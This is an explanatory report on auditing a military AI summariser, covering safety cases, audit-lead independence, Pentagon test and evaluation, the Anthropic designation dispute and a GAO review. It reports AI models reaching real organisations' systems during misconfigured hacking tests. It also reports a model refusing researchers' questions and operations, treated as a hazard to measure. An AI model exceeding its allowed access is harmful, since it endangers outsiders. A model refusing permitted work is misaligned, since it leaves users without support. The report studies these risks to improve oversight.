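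A safety case for a car can also miss hazards by counting only one kind of accident. Automatic emergency braking is a simple guard against hitting whatever is ahead. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing versions gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. San Francisco reported dozens of cases of driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews. Such a taxi could contribute to a death without touching anyone, just as the summariser could by delaying an urgent warning.

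### The Pentagon's claims-based framework

Officials in the Pentagon's AI office and researchers at two defence research organisations have proposed using the same kind of argument for military AI. In their paper, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the top claim for every system is that, throughout its life and within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks.

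The work has three phases. In the first, developers document the system and its use, including foreseeable misuse. They also write the sub-claims and agree on who will review the evidence and how. In the second, they test the system, fix problems, check that the fixes work, and repeat this until the responsible people accept the case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in service, they monitor it, control changes, investigate incidents, and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

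The main advantage is that a single argument combines reviews that different offices usually do separately. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers might check a robot for ordinary software weaknesses but never try altered images that fool its vision. A safety board might confirm that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable without asking what those images would make it do. Each office would approve its own part, but the robot could still injure someone.

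The framework sets no threshold for acceptable risk. Developers set the criteria by which the people concerned express their confidence, and they take guidance from their own organisation on methods and requirements. This is reasonable for a framework that has to cover everything from logistics software to drones, but two programmes could follow it faithfully and accept very different death rates. A system also counts as "assured" once the relevant people are confident in the top claim and have accepted the case, so it is important to know who those people are. Kapusta and colleagues say that practical use will require more detail, and they report no trial showing that the process saves time.

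### Who should set the limit?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have filled this gap with their own weaker limits. Their argument relies on Starr's distinction between estimating how many people a technology is likely to kill, which engineers can do, and deciding how many deaths to tolerate, which is a question of values. In a democracy, that decision belongs to institutions that answer to the public. Starr regarded leaving it to technical experts as a mark of an autocratic society.

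Khlaaf and Myers West cite the language of AI companies' safety frameworks as evidence. In established practice, a safety case shows that a system meets a limit someone has already set. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses a safety case to set the target. Such frameworks also claim that a model will not undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, but they give no figures and don't define "undermine" or "catastrophe". Khlaaf and Myers West worry that a military buyer who sees the term "safety case" will assume that the system meets military standards.

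One proposal is for legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on limits, including whose safety counts and whether human rights law or the law of armed conflict applies. Its proponents admit this could take years or decades.

The criticism of the vocabulary is convincing, because a claim without a number cannot replace a limit such as "fewer than one fatal mishap in 1,000 deployments". Anthropic has since replaced the 2023 policy that the paper quotes, and some of the wording has changed, but an auditor can test any new version the same way, by looking for a limit and asking who chose it.

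Khlaaf and Myers West say that elected representatives, regulators and experts set earlier risk limits together, but the history does not fully support this. American defence officials, not voters, decide who may accept a catastrophic risk from a weapon, and the bands in IEC 61508 are an engineering standard. Public deliberation would therefore improve on much existing practice rather than simply return to it.

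The companies can reply that their frameworks address a different danger, and that capability thresholds are meant to show when a model could give someone serious help with, for example, a biological weapon, so that the developer can add safeguards first. That danger has no accident record and no fixed use to analyse. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that applying systematic safety methods to capability evaluations can be constructive. Both kinds of limit seem necessary, but a model that stays below every capability threshold could still misidentify a parade as an attack when a patrol relies on it.

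Another reply is that waiting does harm. Kapusta and colleagues say that uncertainty about testing and approval has slowed the adoption of many AI systems, and that the military must field them faster to stay competitive. In the earlier example, the summariser detected 18 of the day's 20 real threats, while analysts working without it could find only four. They would have to keep working without it during a ten-year debate about tolerable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that rushed adoption may weaken a military by filling it with unreliable and insecure systems. Neither argument works for all systems, and the case for speed is stronger for a tool that helps analysts find articles than for one that proposes targets.

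The strongest reply is that a system should be acceptable if it is safer than the people it replaces. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this test, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, and that safety concerns the harm a system causes, not how well it performs its task. The first point is a good reason for caution, but the second doesn't rule out the comparison, because human analysts also send false warnings and auditors can count the harm from those.

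A better objection is that an average doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose that, compared with human analysts, the summariser prevents three deaths among Marines each year and causes two among villagers. Fewer people would die overall, but the villagers would be worse off and would have had no say. The car example suggests that the public does not treat such deaths as interchangeable either. Auditors could therefore require the tool to do at least as well as human analysts and to stay within a separate limit on harm to outsiders, set by someone who neither sells the tool nor runs the programme.

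## The audit lead: expertise, duties and independence

The audit lead is the one person who must answer for the conclusion on whether the summariser is safe enough for the ship to use. The lead sets the scope, chooses and directs the team, and signs the report. Other people do most of the testing, so the lead mainly decides what they test and whether the results support a conclusion.

Few people have led a safety audit of a generative model, so most of the guidance comes from older roles. The audit annex of the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815* (2026) explains how to audit a defence organisation's safety management and sets out the team leader's duties step by step. It follows ISO 19011, an international guideline for auditors. It does not cover AI, but most of the duties would be the same.

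### From the first visit to the signature

For most audits, the leader visits the organisation at least three months before the work starts. They agree on the scope, explain the method and discuss which risks need a closer look. The leader also asks for documents such as incident data, earlier audit reports and records of staff shortages. Both sides then make an agreement that covers the audit's authority, scope, method, resources, timetable and outputs.

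An AI audit needs extra terms, and the lead should settle them at this point, because the supplier has little reason to accept them later. For the summariser, the supplier would have to provide the exact version that the ship will use, let the team run it where the supplier cannot watch, and promise not to train on the test articles. The unit would have to let the auditors interview analysts and read the tool's logs. Both could correct factual errors in the draft report but not block it. Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

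The scope may have to grow during the audit. The UK Ministry of Defence lets auditors follow an "audit thread", a trail of evidence that leads outside the original scope. Suppose an analyst mentions that planners paste summaries into their target lists. The audit lead has to decide whether to investigate, which takes time from other tests, or to report that the audit did not cover the practice.

Only information that the team can verify counts as evidence. If an officer says that analysts always open the original article, the lead should ask for the logs.

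When several auditors work together, the ministry expects them to agree on their findings before they present them. This is reasonable when the finding is a missing training record, but pressure to agree could hide a serious doubt about a model. For example, the statistician might accept that analysts caught 80 of 100 planted errors, while the Tagalog linguist thinks the errors were too easy to spot. The lead should first look for a test that would settle the disagreement, such as planting harder errors. If there is no time for one, the report should describe the disagreement and explain why the lead took one side.

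At the closing meeting, the audit lead presents the findings so that the organisation can check the facts. The lead then writes the report, which gives one of four ratings: substantial, moderate, limited or unsatisfactory assurance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead of an AI audit should sign the report personally, because a similar requirement improved results in financial auditing.

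### When to withhold a judgement

The lead does not always have to give a rating. The UK Ministry of Defence considers it inappropriate to complete the evaluation when, for instance, the safety management system is unfinished or undergoing major change. The lead should then identify the gaps and offer help. An unfinished system is still a finding and probably needs urgent action.

The lead of an AI audit could face similar cases. The supplier might replace the model halfway through the audit, or the unit might not know who will read the summaries. The honest conclusion would be that the auditors cannot tell whether the tool is safe. The lead should add to the report that nobody should rely on the tool in the meantime, because a busy commander could read "no conclusion" as "no problem found".

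A lead who is short of time can also narrow the conclusion. NPR reports that SecureBio had only a few days to assess OpenAI's Astra model, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. The summariser's auditors might judge only the Korean articles and leave the other two languages for later.

The ministry's offer of help creates a difficulty. The ministry accepts that safety auditors often do some consultancy, provided that this does not compromise their independence. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consultancy. Their rule is safer for an AI audit, because a lead who designed the summariser's new filter would later have to judge it. The lead can describe what the filter fails to catch and leave somebody else to fix it.

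### Keeping tests away from real targets

In 2026, AI models reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured external tests. A test of a model's hacking ability needs a target, usually a set of imitation computers on a closed network. If someone leaves an internet connection open, the model may attack a real company instead.

The lead is responsible for people outside the test as well as for the accuracy of the results. Before the first run, someone who did not build the test network should try to break out of it. During the run, someone with authority to stop the test should watch the network traffic. The lead should also agree in advance on who will warn an outside organisation if the model reaches it, and how quickly.

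The summariser only writes text, so it is much less likely to break into anything. But the planted errors are false threat warnings, and a patrol could act on one that got out of the test set-up. Before planting any, the lead should have someone send a harmless marked message through the set-up to check that it doesn't reach the commander's screen.

### The expertise a team needs

Each kind of expertise in the table prevents a particular mistake. The examples are from the summariser.

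| Expertise | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| System safety | Treating a low error rate as a low risk without asking what people do after an error |
| Machine learning | Testing the model with different settings from those on the ship |
| Statistics | Counting 3,000 runs on ten articles as 3,000 independent tests |
| Security | Assuming that no enemy will write an article to mislead the model |
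| Human factors, the study of how people work with equipment | Relying on analysts to catch errors that their screens do not let them see |
| The field of use, here intelligence work and the languages | Marking a ceremonial salute as an attack, or missing a threat that any local reader would recognise |
| Law | Signing a contract that lets the supplier suppress the report |

One person may cover two or three of these fields, but hardly anyone covers all seven. If one organisation lacks the skills, Brundage and colleagues recommend that it hire subcontractors, with a lead auditor who coordinates them and takes responsibility for the whole audit. They warn that responsibility can become diluted in such teams. They also want the lead to see the results of any separate security assessment, so that the team doesn't miss risks that lie between ordinary security and attacks specific to AI. In the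 summariser's case, a security specialist might check the servers and a machine-learning specialist the summaries, without either asking who can insert an article into the news feed.

The lead needs to know enough statistics and programming to notice when a specialist's result does not support the claim, but does not need to be the team's best statistician or programmer. System safety is probably the most useful background, because engineers in that field already connect hazards, tests and human behaviour in one argument.

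### Khlaaf's career as an example

Heidy Khlaaf, whose work on hazards and the operational design domain appears throughout the earlier stages of the audit, combines several of these fields. According to the biography in her 2023 response to the NTIA, she had led many system safety audits, including under IEC 61508 and the aviation software standard DO-178C, and had worked on systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants. With colleagues at OpenAI, she adapted the military hazard analysis to the Codex model. By 2023 she was directing machine-learning assurance at Trail of Bits, and she later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute.

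This gives her experience in safety, machine learning and security. To audit the summariser, she would still need people who know Tagalog and people who know how intelligence analysts work.

She is also now an advocate. The AI Now Institute campaigns on AI policy, and Khlaaf has argued publicly that language models are too unreliable to help choose targets. Her arguments may well be right, but a company that sells targeting software could fairly object if she led its audit, because she has already stated a view on the main question. Someone who had publicly promised that AI would make strikes more precise would be just as poor a choice. Either could review the hazard list or the draft report, as long as the report disclosed their position.

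### Britain's independent safety auditor

British defence projects have used independent safety auditors for decades. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Statement of Work for Independent Safety Auditor* (2015), a contract document for an air surveillance and control system, quotes the definition in Defence Standard 00-56. Under this definition, the auditor is a person or team from an independent organisation who checks whether safety work follows the plan, is effective and suits its objectives, and whether its outputs are "correct, valid and fit for purpose".

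That last duty goes beyond the definition of a functional safety audit in the international standard IEC 61508, which Khlaaf quotes. Under that definition, an audit examines whether procedures are suitable and whether people follow them. An auditor could therefore confirm that the summariser's developer had followed its test procedure without checking whether the error rate was correct. The British definition is the better model for an AI audit because such an audit depends so heavily on test results.

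The contract required a named lead auditor. Every named auditor needed a relevant degree or equivalent and chartered membership of a professional institution. The auditors had to be independent of the ministry's project team, its suppliers and its safety contractors. They would attend three two-day workshops on hazards, review safety documents and report to the project's safety committee. The client could comment on drafts of the audit plan, but the audit reports were exempt from its review because they were independent advice.

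Other terms weakened this independence. The project's safety manager directed the auditors' tasks, approved each named auditor and decided whether to accept each deliverable. The auditor also helped to choose the supplier, scoring up to five initial questionnaires and three full bids on safety. An auditor who had given the winning bid a high score might later be reluctant to find serious faults in the product.

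The profession knew that auditors could face pressure from whoever paid them. *Challenges for MoD ISAs* (2012), a set of slides from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), raises the question of whether "he who pays the piper calls the tune". It describes the auditor as acting for potential future victims, and mentions that auditors had lost contracts for not being challenging enough. Another IET document quotes a review that found the auditors' role and independence inconsistent across the Ministry of Defence's procurement arm. Project teams generally hired the auditors, and nobody analysed their findings for lessons that other projects could use.

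The slides cite the Nimrod case as a warning. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the independent adviser on the aircraft's safety case had supported the case without reading the manufacturer's reports. The adviser was a separate company, but its formal independence did not ensure a proper review.

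The UK Ministry of Defence's munitions guidance, *DSA 03.OME Part 1 Chapter 14 Audit* (2021), asks only that complex or high-risk programmes consider appointing such an auditor.

### How much independence a risk requires

IEC 61508 links the assessor's independence to the safety integrity level of the system. The table follows the summary in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*.

| Level | Minimum | Preferred in many cases |
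|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | |

The reason, according to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), is that people tend to confirm their own work, and higher risks call for stronger protection against that tendency. Intertek and Yokogawa both sell independent assessments, so they benefit when customers choose the stricter option.

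An "independent organisation" can sometimes be part of the same company. Omron, which makes automation equipment, cites a note in the standard that allows a company to use its own assessors if they have the right skills and their management and resources are separate from the development team's. By the same reasoning, an armed service could use its own test unit, as long as the unit did not report to the officer who wanted the tool.

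The table is only a rough guide for AI. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that the 2010 edition of the standard does not permit AI in safety functions, so there is no integrity level to look up for the summariser. But a threat it invents could get someone killed, and that is reason enough to choose an audit lead from outside both the supplier and the programme.

The summariser's audit would also take more work. Lundteigen describes an assessment in which one or two people prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two interviewing people and checking a sample of the main documents. They can work this quickly because the engineers have already produced the evidence. The summariser's auditors have to produce much of their evidence themselves, including 3,000 checked summaries.

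ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. These bodies must show that their auditors are competent in AI as well as in auditing, which helps a buyer judge whether a certificate is credible. But the certificate covers the organisation's management system, so a lead auditor could properly award one without measuring how often the supplier's summariser hallucinates.

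### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At higher levels, auditors get access to more information and rely less on trust. The cost figures are rough estimates, and the dates are the paper's forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
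| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training records; internal safety documents; interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff; authority to examine any decision | Possibly early 2027 |
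| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records that nobody can alter unnoticed; inspections of hardware and sites, some without warning | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They might find that a model can write working attack code, but they would not notice if the company hid another model from them. An AAL-2 audit should catch carelessness, including a company's habit of reporting only its best test results. AAL-3 should catch most deliberate concealment. AAL-4 is supposed to convince even a rival government, and the paper compares it to checking compliance with an arms-control treaty.

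Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Practice in September 2026 often fell short even of AAL-1. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. That month, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. This could provide the access AAL-2 requires, but the evaluators would also have to test the company's claims and be independent of it.

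An audit of the developer, even at AAL-4, would help the audit of the summariser but could not replace it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a product built on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. The summariser's lead could rely on an AAL-2 report for facts about the model's training and security, and spend the budget on articles and analysts.

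### Payment, disclosure and cooling-off periods

The paper's rules on independence are strictest for the lead auditor. The lead should own no shares in the company under audit and should disclose indirect interests, such as a fund that holds its shares. Other members of the team may own shares if they disclose them. Payment must not depend on the result. Auditing firms should separate auditing from consulting and avoid relying on any one client for much of their income.

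People who move between an AI company and an auditing firm, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues do not specify its length, and they would allow a recent employee with scarce skills to do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor, but not to lead the audit. A firm might abuse this exception by appointing a lead in name only while the subcontractor does the real work, which is another reason to make the lead sign.

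Even on a fixed fee, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues mention that auditing became a rubber stamp in parts of finance before the 2008 crisis. The money could instead come from insurers, a common fund distributed by regulators, or a levy on the industry. The paper calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026 but does not choose one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

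Free access can also influence an evaluator. NPR reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said in one report that access to unreleased models and free computing power gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It otherwise takes no payment from them. METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. Accenture has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to other firms, and the two companies did not mention this possible conflict in their press releases about the new evaluators.

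METR's disclosures do not remove its conflicts of interest, but they let readers take them into account. If the lead auditor for the summariser had once worked for the supplier, the buyer should learn this before choosing the lead.

### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Under rules like these, a small supplier may be unable to pay $1 million for an audit and might drop a useful product as a result. Khlaaf replied to an earlier version of this objection in 2023. She applied the ALARP test of grossly disproportionate cost and pointed out that nobody had shown what such measures would cost AI developers. She also thought the full methods of safety-critical engineering would be too rigorous for ordinary AI products. Buyers could also reduce the cost by sharing an audit. If 20 buyers split a $1 million audit of the underlying model, each would pay $50,000 and could then test its own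 use of the model.

Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where a few people examine confidential files in a closed environment and take no part in commercial decisions. Auditors could also work at the company's offices or on computers the company secures, provided the company cannot watch the tests.

Military secrecy is harder to handle. The British air surveillance contract involved mostly low-level official information, which many auditors could see. An audit of software that reads secret intelligence would need people with security clearances. A lead who isn't allowed to see the results cannot properly answer for the conclusion, even if others on the team can see them. The lead should get clearance or leave that part of the audit out of the signed judgement.

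There are also few people to choose from. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, told NPR that the field of evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised groups had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most capable models. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies at some point. Safety experts are also likely to have crossed paths with each other. Khlaaf and Bloomfield, for example, wrote a paper together in 2019.

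Strict independence makes the shortage worse. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditing firm's yearly fees may count as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that charged one company $1 million a year would need total yearly fees of about $6.7 million to stay below 15%, or $10 million to stay below 10%. Few nonprofits with 20 employees earn that much from audits. Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit for AI may have to be higher.

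They would also train academics to join audits, and protect auditors who follow good practice from some lawsuits. Without that protection, audit firms might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems for fear of being sued over a bad result. Until there are more auditors, a reasonable compromise is to be strict about the lead and more flexible about specialists, whose work the lead can have someone else repeat.

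### What the Cruise review asked

After an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how the company had responded. Exponent, an engineering firm, studied the technical causes. Cruise published both firms' findings in January 2024.

The lawyers interviewed 88 people and collected more than 200,000 documents, mainly to establish whether Cruise had misled regulators and the public about the dragging. They did not find that its leaders had intended to deceive regulators, but they criticised poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. In several meetings, staff had played a video of the accident without mentioning that the car had dragged the woman, and a poor internet connection sometimes stopped officials from seeing it clearly. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the impact as a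 side collision. The car therefore tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

These were important questions, and Cruise deserves some credit for publishing unflattering answers. They were also the questions one would expect from a company under investigation and a team led by lawyers. A safety engineer leading the review might have spent more effort on whether Cruise's hazard analysis had considered a person trapped under the car, and which other hazards it had missed. The review explained one accident and the company's conduct after it, which is different from judging whether the whole fleet was safe enough to return to the road.

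The same could happen if a false warning from the summariser led to a death. A lawyer hired by the supplier might ask what the supplier had told the navy about error rates, while a psychologist might ask why the analyst had believed the warning. Before accepting the job, a lead should write down the questions the client wants answered and add those the people at risk would ask. If the client refuses to include the added questions, the lead should say so on the first page of the report.

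### What the rules of 2026 require

NPR reported that the companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 voluntarily pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. They also promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. Evaluators told NPR that there were no standards for how they should work with the companies or what their reports should include. The accord covers the developers' own practices, so it would not require anyone to test a summariser aboard a warship.

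Several American states have considered their own rules. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, introduced the same year, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Neither bill was written for military systems. Illinois's SB 315 also deals with outside auditors, so a lead should check its current text before relying on NPR's report that no law requires outside evaluation. A state has little power over how the federal armed forces use a tool, even if it can regulate the company that makes it.

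For a military audit, the contract has to provide most of the lead's independence. An office outside the programme should choose the lead and pay a fixed fee, whatever the result. The lead should be able to send the signed report directly to the official who will accept or reject the risk. The contract should also let the lead stop the audit and explain why, without losing payment for the work already done.

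## How military AI is tested and audited

Armed forces test their own equipment, so an outside audit lead would join a process already under way. In this process, called test and evaluation, the military measures a system's performance before and after units receive it. The table shows the six main steps in the United States, who is responsible for each, and what each would involve for the summariser.

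| Step | Question | Who is responsible | For the summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Does the system do what the contract specifies? | The programme and its supplier, under policy from the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Error rates on test articles |
| Operational testing | Can ordinary troops do their job with it in realistic conditions? | The service's own test agency; the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees selected programmes | Analysts at sea, with planted errors |
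| Legal review | Is the weapon lawful? | Lawyers of the service that wants it | Probably none, because it is not a weapon |
| Authority to operate | Is the risk to the network acceptable? | An authorising official, under rules from the Chief Information Officer | Security checks on the software and its servers |
| Fielding | Should units get it? | The programme manager or a more senior acquisition official, depending on the risk | A signature that accepts the remaining risk |
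| Monitoring | Does it still work? | The service that uses it, with guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Logs, spot checks and new tests after updates |

Before granting software an authority to operate, an official judges whether it might let in an intruder or leak data. This authority is easy to mistake for a safety approval, but a summariser that has it could still describe food deliveries as arms deliveries.

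The Chief Information Officer's newest rules come closer to addressing safety. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified input, a person must approve AI changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. These requirements would also suit the summariser, but the instruction covers only software development, so it doesn't apply to a threat warning drafted by AI.

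Several of the department's offices have moved, and the department now uses "Department of War" as a secondary name. According to GAO, the CDAO, which leads on AI across the department, reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved under Research and Engineering. So the people who write the guidance on responsible AI now work for the official in charge of developing new technology.

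Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for drones and other unmanned systems, who would report directly to the top of the department. In September, Hegseth added a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a pathway to it due by October 2027. Officials were still settling the details in December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

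According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the portfolio manager handles developmental testing, and a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. Giving the task force all three jobs could shorten the time between a failed test and a better design, but it also means that the same people judge whether a drone is ready and deploy it.

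### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

A summary from the Department of War lists the main requirements. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must have performed well under realistic conditions. Its users must follow the law of war and the weapon's safety rules. Any AI in the weapon must fit the department's ethical principles.

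Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 edition clarified which weapons need this approval, according to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing-technology programme. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic objects that high officials can waive this review "in cases of urgent military need", and that neither edition explains what level of judgement is appropriate.

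CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the directive's 2023 edition, pointed out that the directive banned no weapon and that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy, though people often assume the directive requires one. The directive also exempted cyber weapons.

The directive applies to functions in weapon systems, so it does not cover a language model that summarises newspapers. Targeting software is harder to classify. The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, which may find, track and rank targets but attack only those an operator has selected. It therefore applies if a missile battery's own software ranks targets. It probably doesn't apply if planners rank the same targets on an office computer and then send an aircraft, because the computer isn't part of the weapon, though a wrong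 ranking could kill the same people.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions need an update. In practice, an auditor should ignore the label and trace how the system's output is used. If a summary can end up on a target list, the audit should examine that path even when no directive requires it.

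### A smaller test office and a 30-day deadline

Congress created the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to assess independently whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. He said that other offices duplicated much of its work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

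The services' own test agencies still test weapons despite the staff cut at DOT&E, but each agency belongs to the service that wants the weapon. According to a June 2026 GAO report cited in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a fast-track route to fielding, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. It is unclear from this figure alone how far the staff cut is to blame.

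In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth wanted the department to be able to deploy a supplier's newest model within 30 days of its public release, and told buyers to make this a main criterion when choosing suppliers. The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board with power to waive non-statutory requirements, including rules on testing and authority to operate.

Statute requires operational testing of the largest weapons programmes before full production, and the board cannot waive that requirement. A summariser is far too small to fall under it. Most of the rules that would require testing a summariser are the department's own, so the board could waive them.

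Thirty days may be enough for these tests. The accuracy test described earlier needs about 3,000 articles. If two readers each spend eight minutes on an article and two minutes on its summary, the work takes 1,000 hours. The readers can do 800 of those hours, reading the articles and listing the threats in them, before the new model exists. Checking the summaries takes the other 200 hours, or 100 for each reader. The planted-error test would add about 12.5 hours for each of ten analysts.

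A ship with a prepared set of articles and two available linguists could therefore meet the deadline for this one use, but a unit that starts collecting articles on release day almost certainly could not. The department as a whole would also struggle. If a tenth of its 378 known AI uses depended on the same model and each needed 200 hours of checking, the work would occupy about 44 people full-time for the 30 days, and they would have to repeat it at the next release.

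### The dispute with Anthropic

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, including on classified networks. In contract talks, Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans from the permitted uses. It objected to the surveillance on moral grounds, but its objection to the weapons was about safety, since it said current models were not reliable enough.

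On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations.

In August a judge in California struck down one of the designations, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. In mid-November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advised contractors that they still faced legal risk if they relied on Claude for government work.

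The appeals court found it reasonable for the government to fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government could point to an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions. Anthropic had also objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped a claim that the company could manipulate the model once it was deployed.

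An auditor needs to know how often the model refuses, though the judges did not, because they had to decide whether Hegseth's view was reasonable. Refusals belong in the hazard table alongside missed threats, with a rate measured on realistic requests. If the summariser refused to summarise one in 50 articles about bombings, about two of the 100 articles in a deployment that describe a real threat would come back blank. A blank is less dangerous than a summary that omits the bomb without any sign, provided the screen shows the gap and someone opens the original. It could be much worse if there is no time to read the original during an attack.

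Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons resembles the list of uses outside the operational design domain that auditors ask every supplier for. GAO reports that under the January strategy, Responsible AI means using models free from usage-policy limits on lawful military applications. The Pentagon can reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful operations it may carry out, but a use can be lawful even if nobody has tested the model for it. If buyers treat every exclusion as a political condition, suppliers have a reason to stop documenting the exclusions that identify untested uses.

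### GAO's review of October 2026

GAO's review of 14 October 2026 is the most detailed public examination of the Pentagon's own safeguards. Congress had asked GAO to review how the department oversees "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum set six tenets for this approach, and a 2022 plan broke them down into 64 lines of effort.

GAO surveyed ten components, meaning organisations such as the Army or Cyber Command, and asked each about one use of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Two other press accounts describe the survey differently, but both are right. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a report by NPR, describes ten officials answering about ten weapons and tools, while Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles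 to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) refers to ten components.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025. Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. Four said none of their system's requirements matched the tenets. Seven expected their system's output to be monitored continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether it would be.

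The four teams that identified no risks should cause more concern than the six that found some, although news reports treated the six as the worrying ones. A competent hazard analysis of almost any military system finds something, so "no risks identified" more likely means that nobody had looked hard. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may be a fair excuse. The three teams that did not know about monitoring have less of an excuse, because someone has to fund it and design the logs before the system goes into service.

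The department had also fallen behind on its own plan, with 29 of the 64 lines of effort incomplete as of April 2026. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The working council where the components share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have eased difficulties they had in those months.

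GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the department, which had reported 378 and probably had more. The offices themselves supplied the answers, most of them before the January 2026 strategy existed, so they provide little evidence of its effects. GAO also audited management, examining whether the components had rules and committees. A component could therefore have answered every question well even if its targeting software mistook civilian vehicles for military ones.
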